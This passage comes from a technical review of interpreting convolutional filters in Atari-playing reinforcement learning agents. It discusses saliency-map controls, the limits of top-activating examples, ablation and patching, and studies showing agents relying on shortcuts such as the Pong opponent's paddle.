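These values are only a rough guide because trained weights are not random, and the real values may be higher. Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random signals backward from near the top of trained classifiers and measured how similar the signals in each pair became on the way to the input. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule they tested except DeepLIFT.

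In the first layer, the map of a single unit is a copy of the filter's weights, so randomising the filter replaces the map completely. This no longer holds if the trace starts from the whole feature map, as it does after a search by mean score. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a nearly identical case, with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In an even area of the image, the same units are on around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, some of these units switch off and the value changes. The map therefore shows edges, whatever the filter's weights are.

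A one-dimensional example shows the same effect. The row of pixels is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, a bright object on black, and the filter covers two pixels at a time.

| | Map for the seven pixels |
|---|---|
| Filter (2, −1) | 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, −1, 0 |
| Filter (−1, 2) | 0, −1, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 |

The two filters are mirror images. The first responds most strongly at the right edge of the object and the second at the left edge. Yet in absolute values both maps cover the whole object and one pixel beside it, so a viewer would probably conclude from either one that the filter detects the object.

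### Why Atari screens make the error easy

Nie and colleagues' reasoning implies that guided backpropagation should reproduce a DQN's input rather badly. Each first-layer filter in a DQN has 256 weights, compared with 27 in their example. A good copy would therefore need roughly ten thousand filters, but a DQN has 32. The filter windows also overlap less, with each pixel lying in 4 windows in a DQN and about 12 in their test network.

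On an Atari screen, however, a very poor copy is enough to mislead. Suppose a network with random weights and no biases receives a stack of Breakout frames showing a ball one pixel wide on a black background. In an all-black window, every weighted sum is zero, so no first-layer filter fires and no signal passes back through that window to the pixels. Only windows that contain the ball or another object can add anything to the map. A ball at rest and away from the border falls in four windows, which together cover 12×12 pixels. The map is blank everywhere else except around other objects. When the map is blended with the frame, a highlight appears around the ball, although the network's filters have learned nothing.

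The plain gradient has the same problem here. It gives noise in a random network, but it passes only through units that are on, so the noise appears only around the objects. After the program takes absolute values and blurs them, noise around a ball looks like a highlight on the ball. Comparing the guided map with the plain gradient therefore isn't enough for a black screen, though it helps with photographs. The deconvnet doesn't depend on which units are on, so it would spread its pattern over the background as well.

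A filter with a positive bias can fire on black areas of the frame, so its map need not be blank there. In games with a plain grey background, such as the water in Seaquest after conversion to greyscale, some filters fire everywhere. But the same filters fire in every window of uniform background, and the pattern of active filters changes only where there is an object.

When guided backpropagation only redraws its input, this is easier to notice in a photograph, because the outlines of the grass and the fence appear along with the cat. Almost everything visible in a Breakout frame matters in the game, so a redrawn frame looks like a list of the things a good player would watch.

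### Two controls for a blend

When a picture blends the filter with the frame, separating them requires comparison pictures for the same frame. The first control replaces the weights of the filter and every layer below it with random ones, then traces from the same unit position. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is one way to randomise them while keeping their overall size and spread. The trace should start from 1 in all the pictures, because the randomised filter may not fire on this frame. A single random network can be unusual, so 20 or more are better. The network saved before training also works as a control, and the epoch-0 pictures on the DQNViz slides could serve if they show the same frame as the later ones.

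The second control keeps all the trained weights but traces back from the other filters in the same layer, again at the same position. There are 63 others in the second or third layer, and tracing them all takes little time. This control is needed because a map can differ from the random ones without showing anything specific to its filter. For example, if training has turned most of the first layer into edge detectors, every second-layer map may consist of edges.

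| Maps from random weights | Maps from other filters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The frame and the architecture produce the picture |
| Different | Similar | The picture reflects the trained lower layers, not this filter |
| Similar | Different | The picture depends on this filter, and random networks happen to draw the same object |
| Different | Different | The picture depends on this filter |

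Yona and Greenfeld describe the case in the third row. The best way to avoid it is to choose a frame with several objects inside the unit's receptive field. If the ball is the only object there, all the maps may fall on it, and the first row would be inconclusive too.

The comparison should cover only the receptive field. All the maps are zero outside it, so a similarity measure computed over the whole frame would be high for any two of them. The comparison should use both the signed maps and their absolute values, since the two filters in the one-dimensional example look much more alike without their signs.

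There is no fixed threshold for calling filters similar. Even unrelated filters should have a similarity of about 0.3 to 0.5 in the upper two layers, so a value of 0.4 between a filter and its neighbours is not a concern, but 0.9 would be. The average of the other 63 filters' maps estimates what they have in common. If all the maps are first scaled to the same strength, subtracting this average from the filter's own map leaves the part specific to that filter.

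The third-layer submarine filter in Seaquest, which Such and colleagues identified from patches alone, would be a good filter to test. A suitable frame would have a submarine, a fish and a diver within one 36×36 field. If the filter's map highlighted only the submarine, while maps from the random networks and most of the other filters highlighted all three objects, redrawing of the frame could not explain the difference. If all the maps highlighted all three, the blend would add nothing to the evidence from the patches.

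## Whether the strongest response tells what a filter detects

A guided map that differs from both sets of control maps shows which pixels drove one filter in one state. Calling the filter a ball detector goes much further, because the label also covers all the states that nobody has looked at. It can mean three things:

1. The filter fires on this state.
2. The filter fires whenever a ball is in view.
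3. The filter fires on nothing but balls.

A top-activating state proves only that the filter fires on that state. It doesn't prove that the filter fires on everything a label covers, or that the label covers everything the filter fires on. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why these two claims need separate tests, using the example of a unit that fires on pets. The test images include two dogs, a cat and some images without pets. The label "dog" passes the first test because the unit fires on every dog. "Animal" passes the second because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, but only "pet" passes both.

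Real units can pass one check and badly fail the other. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labels 64 units of an image classifier and confirms a label if at least 80% of new images of the labelled thing activate the unit. For one confirmed unit, labelled "snowy mountain", 95% of snowy mountain images activate it, but so do 53% of other images. If one image in a hundred shows a snowy mountain, fewer than 2% of the images that activate this unit show one. Snowy mountains may still activate it more strongly than other images do, since images of the labelled thing produced significantly stronger responses than other images for 29 of the 32 confirmed units.

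### Filters with several triggers

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A filter adds up evidence from many inputs, so different combinations can push the sum above zero. Suppose a filter receives two signals, one for a ball and one for a wall, each 1 if the thing is present and 0 if not. Compare two possible filters:

filter A = max(0, 3·ball + 2·wall − 1)

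filter B = max(0, 4·ball + 4·wall − 4)

Filters A and B both output 4, their maximum, when a ball and a wall are in view together, so they have the same top-activating states with the same scores. But filter A also outputs 2 for a ball alone and 1 for a wall alone, while filter B responds only when both are present. Because the filters differ only in these weaker responses, they can't be distinguished by their top-activating states, however many are examined.

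*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes units in an agent that lands a spacecraft. The agent receives numbers such as height and speed instead of pixels, which makes its units easier to describe exactly. One unit fires when the craft is either very high or moving sideways very fast. Another fires when the craft is low and on the left, so it represents a region of space rather than an object.

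In networks that classify photographs, units that respond to several different things seem to be more common in the later layers. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) measured how far the images that most strongly activate a unit split into groups with different meanings. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the later layers scored substantially higher than the earlier ones.

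Looking at more of a filter's top states can reveal triggers that a shorter list misses. *DUNE* (2026) separates a unit's triggers by grouping its strongest activations, and notes that a longer list of activations may capture more variety. If a second trigger accounts for a tenth of a filter's strongest responses, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that nine independent states will all miss it, but only a 0.5% chance that 50 will. A trigger that produces only medium responses will still be missed unless the list extends down to them.

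A filter may also respond to one thing that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey on the inner workings of networks, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information and doesn't require it to match any human category. For example, a Breakout filter that fires both when the ball is next to a wall and when it is just above the paddle looks polysemantic, but it could be detecting a ball that is about to change direction.

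### A pattern that changes with the data

Top examples can also share a theme when the unit has no simple meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents each sentence by 768 numbers, which they treated as neurons. In each of four collections of text, they found the ten sentences that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or case.

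To see how common this was, the researchers had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values of a random weighted sum of all neurons | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

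The patterns among the top sentences were therefore real, but a random mixture of neurons produced them just as often as a single neuron did. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the model arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to form a cluster of similar ones.

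Recorded play is clustered even more tightly. Unlike BERT's neurons, each filter in a DQN has its own ReLU, which makes it a more natural thing to interpret than a random mixture. The comparison is still easy to repeat by summing a layer's feature maps with random weights, searching for the states where the sum is largest, and checking whether they look as orderly as the filters' top states.

A few unusual examples can also dominate many searches. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lay farthest from the others supplied 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. Removing the unusual questions did not remove the illusion. In a game, a screen that flashes when the player dies could similarly dominate the searches for many filters. If one state is at the top for a dozen filters, that probably has more to do with how unusual the state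 is than with what any of the filters detects.

### What happens below the top

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the images it responds to most strongly. They switched off the units of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each image of a standard test set. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting from the image with the strongest response.

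| Images included, strongest first | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03% of images) | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 15 accounts for almost nine times as much of the effect of switching off a filter as an average image, but the top 15 are so few that other images account for more than 99% of it. The top 15 account for 0.054% of the effect in the first layer and 0.319% in the last group of layers. The figures for a DQN could be very different. Switching off a filter changes nothing in states where it was already inactive, so a filter that is active in only a few states has its whole effect in those states.

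A filter's weaker responses can also have a different subject from its strongest ones. Unit 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker responses are mainly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who looks only at the top images will miss the dogs. Unit 140 responds to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varies with the level. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in the Llama language model, different concepts also tend to occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range, with limited overlap.

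Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each unit by a weighted sum of concepts, such as one weight times the probability that the image shows a dog plus another times the probability that it shows a pet. To test a description, they have a second model use it to predict the unit's response to images not used to write it. In ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. They also replaced the unit's real activation with the predicted one and measured how well this preserved the network's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the result of always predicting the average, their best method scored 0.07 and the earlier ones about 0.02 or less, so even the better descriptions capture only a small part of what these units contribute.

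The strongest responses are still a good place to find clear examples. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) compares activations for inputs with and without a concept in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The two groups overlap heavily except at the highest activations, where almost all the inputs contain the concept. A very strong response can therefore be reliable evidence that a concept is present, but because of the overlap, a weak response is poor evidence that it is absent.

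Top examples can also change a great deal with little change in a network's behaviour. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who controls a network can replace the top images throughout a layer while reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Ordinary training isn't designed to disguise filters, but two agents that play equally well could still have quite different top states.

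### How well people predict a unit from its examples

Despite these problems, top examples help people predict what a unit will respond to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), people saw images that activated a feature map very strongly and very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time with real photographs as examples and 82% with images built by gradient ascent. Guessing would give 50%. This supports searching recorded play instead of constructing an input, at least for predicting responses to real screens.

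Within one experiment, accuracy rose from 73% with a single top photograph to 91% with nine of the strongest and nine of the weakest. A blend of one top-activating state is therefore a poor basis for a label, and a few states that don't activate the filter should appear beside it. Experts did no better than lay people.

The photographs to be judged also came from the two extremes, which made the task as easy as possible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with 767 units from nine image networks. Accuracy was about 80% with real photographs as examples, and the larger and newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, one of the oldest. For two of the networks, the study also replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's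 activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and it fell almost to chance with constructed images as examples.

The harder photographs may belong to a second trigger, which the examples could not have revealed. Zimmermann and his colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak, so they expected the unit to behave the same way in both ranges. But two triggers can also produce a single peak, for example if strong responses to snow overlap with medium responses to dogs.

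Predicting a response is also easier than knowing what caused it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part. People chose the version they thought would still activate the unit strongly. They were right 60% of the time without examples and between 66% and 68% of the time with them, whichever kind of example they saw. Choosing the version that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time.

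For one kind of example in this experiment, the researchers blurred each top photograph except for the patch that mattered most to the unit, so the image resembled a blend. These images helped people no more than the unblurred photographs did. The result doesn't carry over directly to guided backpropagation, which marks single pixels, but it suggests that marking the right place is not enough to tell what a unit detects. For example, people can't tell from a patch showing a dog's head whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the outline.

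### Objects, places and habits in a game

Games make it harder to separate possible causes because their screens vary little. In Breakout, the paddle is always at the same height, and the side walls never move. A competent agent also keeps the paddle near where the ball will land, so the paddle and ball are often on the same side of the screen. If the agent always tunnels through the bricks on the left, the ball will often be near a gap on the left, and a filter that detects the gap will have top states that also show a ball.

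A filter that responds to a particular place on the screen can be mistaken for one that detects an object. A DQN's filter responds to its pattern anywhere on the screen, so it can respond to a place only by responding to something that is always there, such as a wall or the score. Its strongest response will then always be at the same position in the feature map, and any object that happens to be there in the state that produces the strongest response may look like the cause.

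### A ball by the left wall

Suppose a third-layer filter in a Breakout agent has a maximum response of 12.0, at row 4, column 0 of its map. The unit's receptive field covers pixel rows 32 to 67 and columns 0 to 35. In the top-activating state, this region contains the left wall, some of the lowest bricks and the ball, which is moving left and has almost reached the wall. The blend highlights the ball and part of the wall. At least five explanations fit:

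| What the filter detects | Ball in the middle, moving left | Ball in the middle, moving right | No ball on the screen | Ball near the left wall, moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ball | High | High | Zero | High |
| The left wall | High | High | High | High |
| A ball moving left | High | Low | Zero | Low |
| A ball beside the left wall | Low | Low | Zero | High |
| A ball or the left wall, added together | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

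Each row has a different pattern, so these four kinds of state are enough to separate the five explanations. All of them occur in ordinary play. The wall appears without a ball after one ball is lost and before the next is served. When the ball is near the wall and moving right, all four frames should come from after the bounce, or the stack will contain both directions. The bricks should be similar in all the states, since they could also contribute to the response.

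Before choosing these states, it helps to plot the filter's score on every state in the pool. If nearly all scores are between 11 and 12, the filter is probably responding to something that is always visible, such as the wall, and the ball's presence in the top state is close to a coincidence. If the scores range from 0 to 12, one can divide the range into eight equal bands, as Oikarinen and Weng do in their charts, and look at several states from each. Suppose the average score is 7 for a ball moving left in the middle, 1 for one moving right, 0 without a ball and 2 for a ball moving right near the wall. The filter then seems to detect leftward motion, with a stronger response near the wall.

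The next step is to look for states that contradict this explanation, both strong responses without a ball moving left and balls moving left without a response. A program can find them by reading the ball's position from the console's memory. Things that merely look like the ball are also worth testing. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which studies models of computer code, does this with three sets of inputs: the target in its proper role, the same symbols in another role, and ordinary code. In Breakout, the equivalents could be a ball moving left, a single remaining brick or another small bright patch, and ordinary play.

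**Prediction on new states.** *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) follows a similar order for image classifiers, first selecting strongly activating images, then forming a hypothesis about the unit and finally testing it. For a game, the test states should come from separate episodes, to reduce near-duplicates. Suppose there are 10,000 such states and the filter scores above 6, half its maximum, in 4,000 of them:

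| Label | States that fit the label | Of these, filter above 6 | Share of the 4,000 that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball near the left wall | 800 | 380 (48%) | 9.5% |
| Ball moving left | 4,500 | 3,940 (88%) | 98.5% |

The label "ball near the left wall" fails both tests, although it came from the top-activating state. Raising the threshold to 10 makes it look much better. If 300 states score above 10 and 290 of them show the ball near the left wall, the label fits 97% of them. A viewer who saw only the strongest responses would have good reason to believe it.

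"Ball moving left" does well on both, but it doesn't distinguish a response of 7 from one of 12. A more exact description would predict 7 for a ball moving left and 11 or 12 if the ball is also near the wall. The extra detail is worth keeping if it raises the correlation between predicted and actual responses on the new episodes.

Recorded play is not enough to determine why the response is stronger near the wall. A ball in the first eight pixel columns falls only within the receptive fields of third-layer units in column 0, and all of those fields include the left wall. During play, the filter therefore never receives a ball that close to the left edge without the wall, so separating the effects of the ball and the wall requires editing the frame.

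## Whether the agent uses what the filter detects

A filter in a network trained on Breakout may respond reliably to a ball moving left but have no influence on where the agent moves the paddle. The Q-values depend on all 160 filters, and the layers after the convolutions can amplify a filter's response, cancel it or give it no weight. Researchers find out which of these happens by changing the screen or the network and recording how the agent's behaviour changes.

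### How a strong response can leave the action unchanged

A third-layer filter feeds the next layer through 49 × 512 = 25,088 weights. If these are close to zero, the filter has almost no effect, however strongly it responds. Large weights can also have effects that cancel out, for instance when the response excites one unit that raises a Q-value and another that lowers it by the same amount. If other inputs hold a unit well below zero, it stays off with or without this filter's contribution.

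A response that does reach the Q-values may still not affect the choice of action. Suppose filter A adds 2.0 to the Q-value of every action, while filter B adds 0.3 to the Q-value of moving left and nothing to the others:

| | Left | Stay | Right | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | Left |
| Without filter A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | Left |
| Without filter B | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 | Stay |

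Removing A changes the Q-values far more than removing B, but only removing B changes the action. A different action may not change the score either. If the ball is still far away, the agent can stay where it is for one step, move left on the next and still hit the ball. The Q-values, the chosen action and the score are therefore separate measures, and a filter can matter for one without mattering for the others.

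### Changing the screen or the filter

Editing the game state means changing something in the game, such as the position of the ball, and giving the network the resulting frames. Ablation means switching a filter off and leaving the frames as they are. For a state s, an edited state s′ and a network without filter f, the effects on the Q-value of action a are:

effect of the edit = Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a)

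effect of the ablation = Q₋f(s, a) − Q(s, a)

Editing an object in the input shows whether the agent depends on that object, through any of its filters, while ablating a filter shows whether the agent depends on that filter, whatever it detects. Both can change the action even if the agent doesn't use that filter to detect that object. For example, a filter may respond to both balls and paddles, but the agent may use it only for the paddle and get the ball's position from other filters. Editing the ball and ablating the filter could then each change the action.

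*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* examines a spacecraft-landing agent with a neuron that was active when the craft was to the right of the landing pad. Moving the craft from 0.27 to −0.24 on the horizontal axis, which put it to the left of the pad, changed the neuron's value from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from the left engine to the main one. The paper presents this as confirmation of the agent's decision logic. But the move changed the input to every neuron that receives the craft's position, so the agent could have switched engines even if it didn't use this neuron.

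Activation patching tests whether a network uses a component's output by replacing only that output with the one the component produces on a different input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly classifies a recording of rain. The network processes the recording again with one component's output replaced by the output saved from another recording. If the score for "vacuum cleaner" then rises enough to change the answer, that component's output drives the decision. In a DQN, one could run the network on the original frames and replace only one filter's feature map with its map from the edited frames.

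Ablation needs a replacement value too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, from mean ablation, which uses the average over the training data. Zero can be a misleading choice, even though it seems natural after a ReLU. Suppose a filter outputs 5 over empty background and 0 where there is a ball. Setting its whole map to zero gives the later layers the signal for a ball at all 49 positions, which they have never received, instead of removing the filter's information about the ball. Using the filter's average at each position avoids this.

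*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour. A filter can fail this test even though the agent uses it, because another filter can provide the same information. Suppose two filters each output 1 when a ball is present, and a Q-value depends on their sum, capped at 1. Removing either filter leaves the capped sum at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. *Unboxing the Black Box* mentions Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley as a remedy, which estimates a neuron's importance while taking such interactions into account.

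A simpler remedy is to switch off several related filters together and compare the result with switching off the same number of random ones, since damaging any part of a network can affect its output a little. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. For each class, it takes 100 images that the network classifies correctly and switches off the eight filters most closely associated with that class. Accuracy drops from 100% to 61.7%, whereas switching off eight random filters lowers it by only 3.6 percentage points. Strongly amplifying the filters associated with another class changes the network's answer to that class in 76.3% of trials, against 6.7% for random filters. For the class "deer", however, switching off the associated filters lowers accuracy by only 4.7 points more than switching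 off random ones, so a filter's association with a class doesn't guarantee that the network depends on it.

### The Breakout tunnel and the Amidar score

Researchers seldom made such checks in the early work on game-playing agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

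To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are bright in the map, what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and what behaviour follows from it. They tested three such claims by editing the game state in ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set every object's position. Their agents had the same convolutional layers as a DQN but were trained with A2C, which learns action probabilities instead of Q-values. They computed the maps starting from the network's output.

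In Breakout, the map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the brightness should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less bright when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, even if they mirrored the ball and paddle too. These changes show that the agent doesn't treat all tunnels alike.

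This does not rule out a filter that detects tunnels wherever they appear. If the bricks move eight pixels in the 84×84 frame, a third-layer filter's responses to them move one unit and keep their values, as long as nothing else in the receptive field affects them. Only the next layer has separate weights for each position. The agent could therefore have a general tunnel filter and use it only where it normally digs. The experiment also measured the brightness of the map rather than where the agent sent the ball, so it tests the claim about aiming only indirectly.

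Their second case was Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright as the player in the saliency maps. They changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at similar intervals, holding it fixed, and counting down from 3,000. All four lowered the agent's total reward over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died earlier, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. In one type of map, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not which changes would hurt the agent most.

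The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In maps made by blurring parts of the frame, closer enemies were slightly brighter during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, they found a weak correlation for one enemy (−0.13) and detected none for the other four. Something else that varies with distance during play probably produced most of the original pattern.

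The kind of edit also matters. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three:

- A distortion changes pixels without changing the game, like a blur or added noise, and may produce a frame that the game could never display.
- An edit that preserves the relevant meaning, such as mirroring the bricks, changes the game but keeps the tunnel a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" edit changes more than intended. For example, moving the player to test the effect of its position also changes its distance to every enemy.

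### Blurred frames and hidden hints

Greydanus and his colleagues used distortions to make saliency maps. Their method blurs a small region of the frame and measures how much the output changes. If I is the frame, A a blurred copy of it and M a soft mask centred on pixel (i, j), the changed frame and the saliency of that pixel are:

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ [π(I, a) − π(I′, a)]²

Here π(I, a) is the score that the network gives action a before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a DQN, Q-values can replace these scores. The method repeats the calculation for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 changed frames for the paper's 80×80 input.

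This method would map a filter if it measured changes in the filter's response instead of the action scores. Unlike guided backpropagation, such a map measures the effect of a real change to the frame, and it needs no special rule at the ReLUs. But it misses anything that blurring leaves unchanged, such as the inside of a large, evenly coloured object or an empty background. Greydanus and his colleagues blurred only the current frame because their agents received one frame at a time and kept a memory of earlier ones. A DQN receives a stack of four frames, so blurring only the current one would leave the ball sharp in the other three.

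To test whether their maps could reveal when an agent plays well for the wrong reasons, researchers built such agents. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the action a strong expert was most likely to take. One group learned to predict the expert's actions from these frames. A control group received random hints and had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games tested, however, the maps of the agents with useful hints were clearly different and highlighted the hint pixels.

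The experiment is a good test because the researchers knew in advance what these agents relied on. They showed 31 students Breakout videos of one agent from each group, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
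| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18. The maps had a larger effect on what students thought the hint-using agent looked at: 67.7% named the ball without maps, and the same share named the hint pixels with them. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with maps. The researchers attribute this drop to the maps also highlighting the paddle and the bricks.

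The maps probably helped, but every student saw the videos without maps first, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students answered wrongly or couldn't tell. The task was easier than most, because the hint pixels have no role in Breakout and look suspicious when they light up. A shortcut that uses an ordinary object in the game is much harder to notice.

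### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong contains such a shortcut. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a 99.6% correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching the opponent's, which is larger than the ball and doesn't flicker.

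Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut in an agent designed to be readable. It chooses its actions with a decision tree based on named objects and the relations between them. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To see whether ordinary networks did the same, they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Agents with a DQN's convolutional layers, including agents trained as DQNs, dropped from beating the opponent to about the level of random play.

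Saliency maps of these agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, much as the blended Pong pictures by Seng and colleagues did. The maps were right about the opponent's paddle, since hiding it ruined the agents' play. But they raised no suspicion, because a human player also watches all three objects. Greydanus and colleagues examined a different Pong agent, whose map highlighted little besides its own paddle while the ball approached. They attributed this to the predictable movements of the ball and opponent, and concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent. Atrey and colleagues list that conclusion among the claims that nobody had tested.

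The opponent is never invisible in training, so the unfamiliar screen itself might have disrupted the agents. A second version of the game addresses this by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) do this by overwriting the opponent's position in the console's memory whenever the ball's horizontal speed is positive. Performance drops in this version too, even though every object looks as it did in training and only the link between the opponent and the ball is gone. Agents of the readable type learned to play without any information about the opponent, so the shortcut isn't necessary for winning.

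Others had noticed signs of the problem earlier. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), Pong agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball often won with the maximum 21 points, but they played no better than random against a human or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that a standard DQN also depended on its opponent, perfecting a shot towards the top or bottom of the screen that the built-in opponent cannot return.

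The Pong result is a clear reason not to assume that an agent relies on what its filters detect. A filter could detect the ball in every test, with a map unlike those of random networks, and the agent could still be unable to return the ball without seeing the opponent. The agent might use the filter for something else, such as timing. Delfosse and colleagues changed the game but left the network as it was, so their experiments don't show which filters carry the opponent's position.

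Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to 17 games with about 30 variations, most of them meant to make the game easier, such as one that stops all the cars in Freeway. They also had around 130 people practise 15 of the games and then play one variation each. People's scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. The trained networks' scores fell in most variations, and even the most robust type lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

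The researchers conclude that these agents consistently rely on shortcuts. That is plausible for Pong, where they identified the shortcut and stopped it from working. A lower score alone is weaker evidence, because a network can also fail on unfamiliar screens for other reasons. For example, an agent that has only crossed moving traffic has had no practice with stationary cars in its path. To show that an agent relies on a particular feature, an experiment has to change only that feature.

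### Changing features inside the network

In two experiments on other types of game-playing network, researchers identified features by inspection and then changed them directly. One experiment used CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels at random. Researchers searched recorded play for the image patches that most strongly activated features in a middle convolutional layer. They found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws (obstacles that kill the player), and each feature corresponded closely to a single filter. They then edited the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored the buzzsaw feature.

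| Cause of failure | Original network | Buzzsaw feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% of levels | 12.76% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% |

With the buzzsaw feature removed, the agent failed far more often because of buzzsaws over 10,000 levels, but no more often for any other reason. This is strong evidence that the network used the feature to detect buzzsaws. The edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them, because it failed less often than the original network did when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to it, which caused failures at 32.2% of levels. Removing a feature for enemies moving left was slightly less precise. It raised failures from those enemies to 4.69%, but also raised failures from enemies moving right to 0.97%.

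The same researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network develops interpretable features only if its training is varied enough. When they trained on 100 levels, two judges found about 20% of the features interpretable on average, compared with 84% for 100,000 levels. Over the same range, the share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%. But the share of interpretable features fell to 14% at 1,000 levels before rising, and the judges often disagreed. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. If it holds, a DQN trained on one Atari game, with the same layout every time, should have fewer filters that people can interpret from a blend.

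Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers, with 128 feature maps of 16×16 units about halfway through. The researchers looked at these maps and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese.

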